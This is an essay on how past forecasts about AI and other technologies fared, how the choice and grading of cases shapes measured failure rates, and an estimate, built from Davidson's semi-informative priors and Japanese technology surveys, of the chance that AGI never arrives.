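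Five vehicles finished a similar race in 2005, and Google announced in 2010 that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with people aboard who could take over. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Levy and Murnane had doubted that engineers could discover and write down all the rules needed for driving. Waymo's engineers train neural networks on recorded driving, so they don't need a complete set of rules.

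Promises about self-driving cars failed too. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not start carrying paying passengers until June 2025, when it used a few cars in Texas with an employee in each.

Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company compared more than 270 million driverless miles with human driving and found 82% fewer crashes involving injury. But on 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and continued on city streets. Driverless taxis are now in practical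 use, but only in certain places and on certain roads.

The freeway incidents are the kind of failure Dreyfus predicted, in which an unusual fact suddenly matters more than all the ordinary ones. But they don't prove his conclusion right, because people also misjudge unusual situations, and human drivers were involved in more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over the miles Waymo studied.

### Success without understanding

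When a machine did something critics had said it couldn't, they often argued that it had done so without the understanding they meant. Hofstadter said this about chess. Brey (2001) reports that Dreyfus similarly thought solving particular kinds of problems gave no evidence of insight into intelligence itself.

In 1980, when machines could do little that looked like understanding, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. He argued that the answers might be perfect, but the person would still understand none of them.

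This can defend a claim about minds, but not a forecast of what machines will do. Hofstadter predicted which programs would win at chess, and Bar-Hillel predicted which meaning of "pen" a computer would choose. If AGI means a system that can do people's intellectual work, it could arrive without meeting Searle's standard for having a mind.

The defence is more useful as a prediction that a machine without understanding will fail when conditions change. That prediction is sometimes right. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. They found that KataGo often failed to detect an opponent slowly encircling a large group of its stones, a threat no good human player would have missed. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games. But GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score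 on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 shows that some newer systems adapt well to rules that are new to them.

### Any work that a person can do

Simon's broadest promise was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* attributes the sentence to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, the usual attribution. AIWS's *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to another of his books, *The New Science of Management Decision*. Counting from 1965, the deadline was 1985.

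Simon's promise was about what machines would be able to do, not how widely employers would use them. He didn't expect mass unemployment. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he argued that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs, and he expected average incomes to double every twenty years.

No machine came close in 1985. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how much work machines can do. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. At the time, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI's president regarded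 as AGI.

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but Fable 5.2 still falls short on nearly three projects in five. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, whereas Simon's promise included jobs such as bricklaying and nursing. His deadline passed 41 years ago, and the promise remains unfulfilled. He was badly wrong about the date, but that doesn't show that machines will never do all human work.

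One very old claim about what machines can't do is also still partly right. René Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but would "infallibly fail in certain others", because human reason works in every sort of situation while a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. Dreyfus quotes the passage to support his own case. Descartes's argument no longer holds, since a single language model can translate, write programs and prove theorems. His conclusion is still true of every existing machine, though not necessarily of every machine people could build.

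| Claim | Date | Stated deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer will be chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer will prove an important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | Robbins conjecture, 1996; Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's guidance, 2026 |
| Gelernter: machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1960 | 1963 | Missed |
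| Bar-Hillel: no imaginable program can interpret "pen" correctly | 1960 | None | Language models do |
| Simon: machines will be able to do any human work | 1965 | 1985 | Missed and still open |
| Dreyfus: no kind of program can translate natural language | 1965, 1972 | None | Neural networks on digital computers do |
| David Levy: no computer will beat him at chess | 1968 | 1978 | Correct; a computer beat him in 1989 |
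| Hofstadter: no program that only plays chess will beat everyone | 1979 | None | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Hut: Go may take a hundred years | 1997 | About 2097 | AlphaGo won in 2016 |
| Levy and Murnane: rules for a left turn are hard to imagine | 2004 | None | Driverless taxis from 2020, using learned models |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Missed |

Every promise in the table had a deadline and missed it. Most of the denials had no deadline, so a later success could prove them wrong, but no amount of waiting could prove them right. David Levy's denial was correct because he limited it to ten years, and it would have been wrong if he had said "never".

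Simon and Newell's other two forecasts are too vague to score with confidence. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach and two imitations, one by a music professor and one by David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence. Most listeners took the program's piece for real Bach. This is good evidence that the program could imitate Bach, though the listeners were not all critics. Dreyfus judged the forecast about psychology partly fulfilled by 1972, but he doubted that replacing older theories with computer models was an advance.

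### How well people have forecast AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examines 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years from the time of writing, so, like fusion power, it had seemed about a generation away for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' predictions were similar to both non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed. The research group AI Impacts later reported an error in these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the clustering of dates. *AI prediction case study 2*, by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, discusses Dreyfus's 1965 report.

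In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that almost everyone had made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to improve too slowly. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

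Todd was too cautious himself. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person three hours. It reached that level in April. Todd says he underestimated the trend partly because he wasn't sure the faster progress since 2024 would last.

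Optimists look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a list of bold predictions. It had settled five forecasts by August, and only one had come true, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

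Confident sceptics have predicted badly too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu examines the record of Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry who in November 2024 described Meta as a dying company that was adding AI to its products out of desperation. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, imagines AI automating programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had improved at about 65% of the scenario's pace on measurable predictions, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, the advance to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the advance unless AI contributed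 enough to research to compensate.

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in national output or employment by now, and there has been none.

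## How the choice of cases changes the failure rate

AI forecasters look too bold in AI Forecast Ledger's list and too cautious in Todd's comparison. Attempts to score older forecasts disagree even more, with success rates for long-range predictions ranging from 3% to 76%. Much of that range comes from how people chose and graded the cases.

### Which ideas people remember

A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when some kinds of case are more likely than others to enter a sample. Collections of expert blunders tend to feature people such as Newcomb and Rutherford, who dismissed technologies that later worked, and histories of invention mostly cover hopes that were fulfilled. An idea that fails early leaves no products and few documents, so later writers rarely come across it.

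Vague forecasts cause a different problem, because people can easily say they came true. In his bestseller *Megatrends*, John Naisbitt wrote that people would first apply new information technologies to old industrial tasks and then gradually find new uses for them. It is hard to imagine a history of computing that would clearly prove him wrong.

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose inventors and scientists seriously proposed 1,000 technologies over a century, and 600 of them do not exist today. One writer then writes a history of invention, and another writes a book about failed visions of the future. The table gives the assumed chance that each writer includes an idea.

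| Outcome | Ideas | Chance of inclusion in the history | Number included | Chance of inclusion in the book of failures | Number included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary use | 300 | 90% | 270 | 1% | 3 |
| Built and abandoned | 100 | 30% | 30 | 10% | 10 |
| Absent but famous | 50 | 80% | 40 | 80% | 40 |
| Absent and obscure | 550 | 2% | 11 | 2% | 11 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 351 | | 64 |

The true share of technologies that never arrived is 60%. It appears to be 15% (51 of 351) in the history of invention and 80% (51 of 64) in the book of failures. Both include 51 technologies that never arrived, so their rates differ only because the history includes 300 successes and the book of failures includes 13.

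The size of the distortion follows a simple rule:

apparent odds of absence = true odds × (share of absent ideas included / share of arrived ideas included)

The true odds that an idea never arrived are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The history includes 8.5% of the ideas that never arrived and 75% of those that did, so the apparent odds are 1.5 × 0.085 / 0.75, or 0.17, which is a probability of 15%. Anyone who knew both inclusion rates could calculate the true odds from the apparent ones, but nobody knows these rates for real history because nobody has a list of the forgotten ideas.

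The same thing happens with claims that something is impossible. Suppose experts had called 200 of the 1,000 ideas impossible, and inventors later built 20 of those. The experts' error rate would be 10%. But a collection that included 18 of the 20 mistaken claims and only four of the 180 that have held up would suggest an error rate of 82%, which would seem to support Clarke's first law about such claims.

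### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of forecasters whom nobody had picked for being right. He was answering critics who doubted that anyone could say much about the long-run effects of AI. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he explains that he remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", searched for it, and accepted the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

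He then commissioned a small research group, Arb Research, to score them. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and left out their fiction because that was what they were famous for. It extracted every prediction it could find and graded each as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky's main figures cover predictions with a time span of at least 30 years. The last two columns below show how the rate depends on how the in-between predictions are treated.

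| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the middle grade | Right, counting the middle grade as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky calls this record "fine", and Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, calls it neither great nor terrible. The success rate also depends on which predictions count. Asimov's rises from 44% to 73% when counting only claims about what technology could do, and to 83% for difficult technical claims with a definite date, though the last figure rests on five hits and one miss.

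These percentages measure how often the writers were right, and a writer can be right by predicting that something won't happen. Asimov's successes include a 1964 forecast that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and Heinlein's include a prediction that there would be no time travel. A wrong prediction can also describe a technology that now exists. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Arb marked this wrong, but wheeled robots have explored several parts of the planet since 1997.

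The sample may still favour good forecasters. A science-fiction writer whose imagined future soon looked silly may have been less likely to become one of the Big Three, so Karnofsky's search may have picked people who were already partly selected for foresight.

### A stricter scorer

The programmer Dan Luu, who also examined Zitron's record, found much lower accuracy rates in 2022. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Several, including Naisbitt, were too vague to score, and others had made too few predictions or looked too far ahead. Luu gave accuracy rates for three: 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon, 7% for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and 3% for Michio Kaku, based on roughly the first half of Kaku's 1997 book *Visions*.

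Luu graded each sentence as written. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones were in use. A scorer who split the sentence into four forecasts would have counted one success. Luu left out predictions that something "may" happen, since no outcome could refute them. He also objected that Arb gave full marks to some "may" predictions and to forecasts that an existing trend would continue.

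Arb's grades could change on a second reading. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide electronic brain would control all aircraft, and Arb at first marked this correct. Arb had offered a small payment for each correction, and after a reader complained, it changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader considered the prediction a plain miss.

### Why the two scores differ so much

How near misses are scored explains only a little of the gap between Arb's figures and Luu's, which is more than 30 percentage points. Together, the three novelists were right 44% of the time if near misses and ambiguous cases are left out and 37% if they count as wrong, a difference of seven points. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the choice of people and from how strictly each scorer read the predictions.

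Kurzweil's record helps separate these causes, because several people have graded it. Peter Diamandis, his business associate, publicised an accuracy of 86%. Luu checked the list Diamandis cited and found four correct predictions out of 59. Stuart Armstrong organised two other assessments, in which volunteers graded the forecasts on a scale from "true" to "false". According to Karnofsky, the volunteers judged Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false grades outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

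The volunteers' 2019 grades give three different success rates, depending on how they are counted. About a quarter of the clear verdicts were at least weakly true, and 12% of all the grades were a plain "true". Luu averaged the grades for each forecast and found that three of the 105 forecasts, or 3%, came closest to "true".

Strict grading clearly lowers the score, since Luu gave Kurzweil 7%, far below what the volunteers gave him for 2009. The choice of forecasters also affects the score. Even generous graders found most of Kurzweil's 2019 forecasts wrong, and Luu accepts that the novelists would still score well above his futurists if the novelists' near misses counted against them. Nobody has published a test in which both scorers grade the same full list, so we cannot measure the two effects exactly.

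Grading forecasts with a computer program still requires judgment, and even the number of forecasts counted in a text depends on who or what does the counting. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave one of Asimov's newspaper articles to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, with grading rules based on Arb's. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article, and o1 extracted 15. Ten of the predictions on Arb's list matched ones on o1's, and seven of those ten received the same grade. GPT-4o, an older model, extracted as few as six predictions on one run and as many as 17 on another.

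Luu's method is the better guide to whether a futurist's next claim can be trusted, but a poor guide to which technologies fail to arrive. For example, he marked Kurzweil wrong for expecting telephones that translate between languages, and machines that transcribe speech for deaf people, by about 2010. Ordinary phones now do both. A forecaster can also be very accurate when nothing new arrives. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic claims.

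### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) has the longest follow-up of the historical studies and does not draw its predictions from famous futurists. It compared Americans' predictions about technology and its effects with what had happened by the 1970s. Fewer than half had come true, even counting those still in the process of doing so, although the newest predictions had had about 36 years and the oldest about 86.

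The share of predicted technologies that never arrived was probably lower than the overall share of failed predictions, because the sample also included predictions about the effects of inventions, which were significantly less accurate than those about the inventions themselves. The sample also included forecasts that things would stay the same, which did about as well as forecasts of change.

Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Luu concluded the opposite, that deep knowledge of a subject was what his best forecasters had in common. But he acknowledged that he had added those forecasters because he remembered them being right. Experts who knew just as much and were wrong would have been less likely to come to mind. Wise's sample is better suited to this question because Wise compared experts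 and non-experts whether or not they had been right.

### Missed dates and missing events

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used a much larger collection. Open Philanthropy chose 17 reports containing forecasts for at least ten years ahead, including the RAND survey and Kahn and Wiener's book. Mullins's team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology dropped one report that only cited other people's forecasts, extracted 769 forecasts from the rest, and judged 761 specific enough to assess. They established what had happened for 435 of them.

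A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date. A forecast made in 1970 for 1990 looks 20 years ahead, so the event had to happen within six years of 1990, between 1984 and 1996.

By this test, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. The team's tables also record 96 events that happened too early or too late to count. The remaining 187, or 43%, had not happened. Treating the 65% of forecasts that failed as the share that never happened would overstate that share by half.

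Even 43% is too high as an estimate for technologies, because only 128 of the 435 forecasts were about technology. The others covered subjects such as population, energy and economic growth. One forecast was that the world economy would grow by an average of 3.5% a year from 1990 to 2000. If growth in that decade was lower, that forecast can never come true, but a technology that misses its date can still arrive.

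The success rate varied widely by source. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extended measured trends, 19 of 28 forecasts (68%) succeeded. In the RAND survey, which asked for expert opinion, 11 of 61 (18%) did. Across the whole collection, forecasts based on measured trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%. The difference fits Albright's explanation of why forecasts about computers did well, although NASA and RAND were also forecasting different things.

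In 2013, Fye and colleagues had applied the same 30% rule to technology forecasts and found that only 14% of those looking at least 11 years ahead succeeded. Mullins found 36% for that range. His collection included easier subjects such as population, but its technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain the increase. The most likely cause is the choice of documents, because Open Philanthropy had selected reports partly for their analytical rigour.

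Ambiguous wording also made forecasts hard to grade. The "general immunization" in the RAND survey does not exist if it means a single protection against most germs, but if it means vaccines against particular diseases, it existed before the survey. Mullins reports that when a predicted technology seemed older than the forecast, the researchers suspected they had misunderstood the forecast. They handled other vague language with a fixed dictionary, in which "several" meant four to ten and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. A dictionary makes the grades consistent, but it cannot show what the forecaster meant.

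### Military technology in 2020

The highest score comes from a study of weapons and other military equipment. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s or based on work done then. One source was a magazine article and another was a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", and the average grade was 0.76.

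Several rules made it easier for a forecast to succeed. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically advanced country had built a system and qualified it through tests, if a company offered one for sale, or if somebody used one even experimentally. This standard is close to the demonstration test. The technology could also appear at any time up to 2020, while Mullins counted an event that came much too early as a failure. Half-true forecasts earned half a point, but the graders mostly gave 0 or 1, so partial credit probably added little.

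The selection of forecasts also lowered the failure rate. Kott and Perconti left out publications with few technical details and statements too vague to assess, such as one about the "growing role of information". They note that a major American weapons programme often takes about two decades from concept to first use, so some of the technologies expected in 2020 were probably already in development when the forecasters wrote.

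One of Kott and Perconti's rules, by contrast, made failures more likely. When a source said that a technology might be available if research went well, they removed the condition and recorded a plain prediction, which could then fail. Forecasts about gathering and processing information again did much better than those about physical effects.

The high score is consistent with *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on wide reading about past predictions. The post reports an impression that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would be technically feasible, too optimistic about dates, and poor at judging which working inventions people would buy. The military study covered feasibility almost entirely, so its score is better evidence about whether engineers can build what forecasters describe than about whether anyone will use it. The study was also limited to one well-funded field.

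### Rules for a fair count

A fair count starts from a list written in advance, like RAND's, Kahn and Wiener's or Japan's. Researchers can narrow the list, but only by features visible at the time, such as a project's funding or whether a working prototype existed. If they keep only the technologies that are famous today, they bring back the selection effect, because some became famous by succeeding.

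Even a complete list omits technologies that nobody on the panel thought of. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* points out that underwater cities never came, while wireless telephones succeeded beyond even some of their promoters' expectations. Omitting surprises makes forecasters look better at describing the future than they were, though it does not distort the share of forecast technologies that fail to arrive.

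The scorers should also decide what counts as arrival before they look anything up, and apply that test to every item. They should record separately whether each technology met the test and when, so that one that arrived late is not mistaken for one that never arrived. They should count forecasts that something will not happen separately. At least two people should grade each item independently and publish their disagreements, because a single percentage doesn't show how much the result depends on the graders' judgment.

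Finally, the total has to include every item, even those that nobody can verify. Mullins reported rates only for forecasts whose outcomes the team could establish and left out the other 326 assessable ones. Of the 761 forecast events, the number that never happened would be 187 (25%) if all of those 326 happened and 513 (67%) if none did. The true figure is probably nearer the middle, but an event that never happened may be harder to document than one that did, so the 43% among verified forecasts could well be too low.

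## From historical failure rates to a probability for AGI

About 30% of the technologies in Japan's old surveys had not arrived when panels checked them. That figure can't be used directly as the probability that AGI will never arrive, because some of those technologies are only late and others failed for reasons that hardly apply to AGI. AGI's own history also matters, since it has failed to arrive for seventy years but progress has recently been rapid. Simple arithmetic can account for all this, but it needs several assumptions, some of which are guesses.

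### Research as a series of trials

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a research field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked when this person should expect AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

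The model treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases: after n failures and no successes, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). Applied to AI, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Ambitious projects almost never succeed that fast, so Davidson replaced the 2 with an adjustable number:

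chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (n + 1/p)

Here p is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year. If p is 1/300, the chance falls to 1/370 after 70 years without success. Davidson used four reference classes to choose p.

| Reference class | Suggested value of p | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years |
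| Transformative technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1/100 | A higher value would predict too many breakthroughs at once |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | History contains perhaps two |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | The yearly chance that mathematicians settle an open one |

Davidson considered the first class the most informative and the last the least, and called all four arguments fairly weak. His preferred range was 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, which gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving by 2036. Measuring trials by researchers' work or by computing power raised this to 8% or 15% respectively, because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do, so a complete forecast would need to adjust these figures.

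A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online explanation of the model, calls the approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial". Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic, but argues that the formula is still a reasonable way to spread probability over the amount of work AGI might need. He also tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about fifty years, its yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

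### Why the chance of never needs its own number

Davidson's rule cannot give AGI any chance of never arriving. If p is 1/300, the chance of failure is 299/300 in the first year, 300/301 in the second and 301/302 in the third. When we multiply these fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

chance of still waiting after n years = 299 / (299 + n)

This is about 50% after 300 years, 11% after 2,500 and 3% after 10,000, and keeps falling towards zero. The same happens for any p above zero. The rule therefore assumes that research will eventually succeed if it continues forever.

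*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who can invest in several projects, at most one of which can succeed. It shows that if the search is worth starting, it is never worth stopping before it succeeds, yet there is a positive probability that it never succeeds. People can therefore have good reason to keep funding research that will never work.

Research can also slow down. In one version of Davidson's model, a trial is a 1% increase in all the work AI researchers have ever done. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays level, each 1% after that takes longer than the last. The model then gives a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. In theory AGI still arrives eventually, but a wait that long is in practice the same as never.

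Davidson therefore gave a separate weight to AGI being impossible, 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most cautious one. He chose these weights by intuition. He couldn't derive them from his eleven examples of past successes, which show how long success takes but not how often attempts never succeed. He suggested checking how many ambitious predictions from about 1850 to 1920 had come true, but left that for future research. Japan's surveys cover a later period and many less ambitious technologies, but they do include failures.

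### A starting figure from the Japanese surveys

Suppose 30 of 100 forecast technologies still have not arrived after about twenty years. Some failed because few people needed them or something else replaced them. Lack of demand is unlikely to stop AGI. Replacement is also less likely to stop it, because Davidson's definition counts a collection of narrower programs as AGI if together they can do the work. Companies might still automate only the most profitable tasks, so ignoring replacement is slightly optimistic.

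Yokoo gives reasons for 13 missing topics among the 100 that experts in the 1992 survey considered most important and expected by 2009. Seven failed because of technical difficulty alone, two because of social problems, one mainly because of cost, and one because of all three. An alternative replaced another, and there was little need for the last. Without those two, 11 of the 13 remain, or 85%, and 85% of 30 is about 25. But 13 topics are a very small sample. In communications, alternatives had replaced about 30% of the missing technologies in the later surveys, and removing that share from the 30 would leave 21.

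Some of these 25 technologies will still arrive, but nobody knows how many. Suppose that 40% of them, or 10, never arrive. This is the weakest assumption so far. The percentage should be lower for a list of mostly projects like fusion power, and higher for a list of mostly ideas like human hibernation.

The starting never-mass, π, is then 10 out of 100, or 10%. This matches Davidson's central weight but does not independently confirm it, because a different guess in the last step would have given a different answer.

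### Seventy years of waiting

The longer a technology is absent, the more likely it is never to arrive. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, illustrate the reasoning with a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk and is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that it is in the desk falls to 67%, and after seven it falls to 33%. Over the same search, the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 33%. In a group of 61 students, nobody who had to calculate these probabilities got them right.

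*Hope Function*, a forum post about the chapter, applies the same reasoning to checking each year whether AI has arrived. The general formula is

P(never | not yet) = π / (π + (1 − π)S)

S is the chance that an achievable technology would still be absent by now. For the letter after four drawers, π is 0.2 and S is 0.5, so the chance that it was never in the desk is 33%. The comparison with AI is imperfect because nobody knows a last possible year for AGI that would correspond to the desk's last drawer, so the chance of success in the next year doesn't have to rise after each year without it.

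Suppose π is 0.10 and S is 0.5 for AGI. Out of 1,000 similar technologies, 100 would never arrive and 900 would be achievable. Half of the achievable ones, 450, would still be absent. The chance that an absent technology never arrives is therefore 100 out of 550, or 18%.

If an achievable AGI had a 1% chance of arriving each year since 1956, the chance of 70 years without it would be 0.99⁷⁰, or 49%, so an S of 0.5 is about right. The online edition of Falk and colleagues' chapter quotes a similar calculation from 2012 by Muehlhauser and Salamon. They pointed out that 56 years without AI would have had only a 0.3% chance of happening if the yearly chance of success had been 10%, but would have been unsurprising if it had been 1%. The long wait is strong evidence that AGI wasn't easy, but much weaker evidence that it is unachievable.

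Davidson's central value for p gives a higher S of 299/369, or 0.81. The never-mass then rises only from 10% to 12%, because someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from seventy years without it. Starting the count later has a similar effect. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable for a very large project. With a 1% yearly chance since then, S is 0.77 and the never-mass is 13%. Measuring trials by computing power can have the opposite effect, because the amount used has grown so much. Some of Davidson's computing-based versions raise a starting never-mass of 20% to about 40%.

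S would also be much lower if AGI resembled a typical technology in the Japanese surveys. In the example, 90 of the 100 technologies are achievable, and only 15 of those are still missing after about twenty years. S would therefore be at most 15/90, or 0.17, and the never-mass at least 40%. But experts expected most of the surveyed technologies within thirty years, whereas AGI was one of the most ambitious goals in any research field, so a long wait for it is less surprising.

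### How much recent progress matters

The 18% figure leaves out everything AI has learned to do since 1956, including proving famous conjectures and driving taxis. Suppose such progress is five times as likely if AGI is achievable but not here yet as if AGI will never arrive. The 18% figure corresponds to odds of 100 to 450 that AGI will never arrive. Dividing those odds by five gives 20 to 450, a probability of 20/470, or about 4%.

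The factor of five is a judgment, but we can check it by considering the possible causes of failure. Rapid progress in many kinds of intellectual work would be surprising if AGI were too difficult for people ever to build. But if governments were going to ban AGI, or investors were going to stop funding it, we could see much the same progress beforehand as if it were going to succeed.

Eight of the 11 topics kept from Yokoo's list failed at least partly for technical reasons, and the other three failed for social reasons or cost. In the same proportions, the 100 technologies that never arrive would include 73 technical failures and 27 other failures. Suppose the observed progress is ten times as likely for an achievable technology as for a technical failure, and twice as likely as for one of the other failures. The 73 then count as about 7 (73/10) and the 27 as about 14 (27/2), for a total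 of 21, close to the 20 that a single factor of five gives.

About two-thirds of the remaining probability that AGI never arrives then comes from cost and politics. Technical failure accounts for only about 1.5 percentage points, not much more than the 1% chance that AGI is impossible in principle. Even faster progress on today's tasks would therefore do little to reduce the total, because governments could still block AGI and investors could still stop funding it before it is finished.

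### How much each assumption matters

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Values tried | Chance AGI never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast technologies still missing | 30% | 16% to 47% | 2% to 7% |
| Share of these missing for reasons that could stop AGI | 85% | 54% to 100% | 3% to 5% |
| Share of the remainder that never arrive | 40% | 20% to 80% | 2% to 9% |
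| Chance that an achievable AGI would still be absent (S) | 0.5 | 0.93 to 0.17 | 2% to 12% |
| How many times likelier progress is if AGI is achievable | 5 | 20 to 1 | 1% to 18% |

The missing shares come from the Institute for Future Engineering's first checks. The lowest is from the 1977 survey, and the highest is from the 1971 survey with its ungraded topics included. The 54% figure covers only purely technical failures. An S of 0.93 corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/1000.

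The estimate depends most on how strongly a forecaster counts AI progress as evidence that AGI is achievable. A forecaster who thinks it is no evidence at all should keep the probability that AGI is unachievable at 18%, while one who thinks this progress is 20 times likelier if AGI is achievable than if it isn't should lower that probability to 1%. The exact percentage of technologies in the old surveys that haven't arrived matters less than whether they are late or will never arrive.

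The result ranges from 0.1% with the most optimistic value in every row to 78% with the most pessimistic, but hardly anybody would hold either set of views. A moderately optimistic forecaster might choose a π of 5%, an S of 0.8 and a progress factor of 10, which give 0.7%. A moderately pessimistic one might choose 20%, 0.3 and 3, which give 22%. A range of about 1% to 20% is therefore defensible, with 4% as a central estimate.

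The assumptions can also offset one another. Someone who considers AGI extremely difficult may choose a high π, but should also choose a high S, because they would expect AGI not to have arrived yet. With a π of 20% and an S of 0.9, the answer is only 5%.

### Whether AGI belongs with these technologies

AGI may have too little in common with solar cells and traffic systems for their failure rate to be useful. Reviewers of Davidson's study suggested other reference classes, including ancient and extremely difficult ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon. Only the last of these six has happened. If 40% of the other five never happen, π is 33%, and the same adjustments for waiting and progress give AGI a 17% chance of never arriving.

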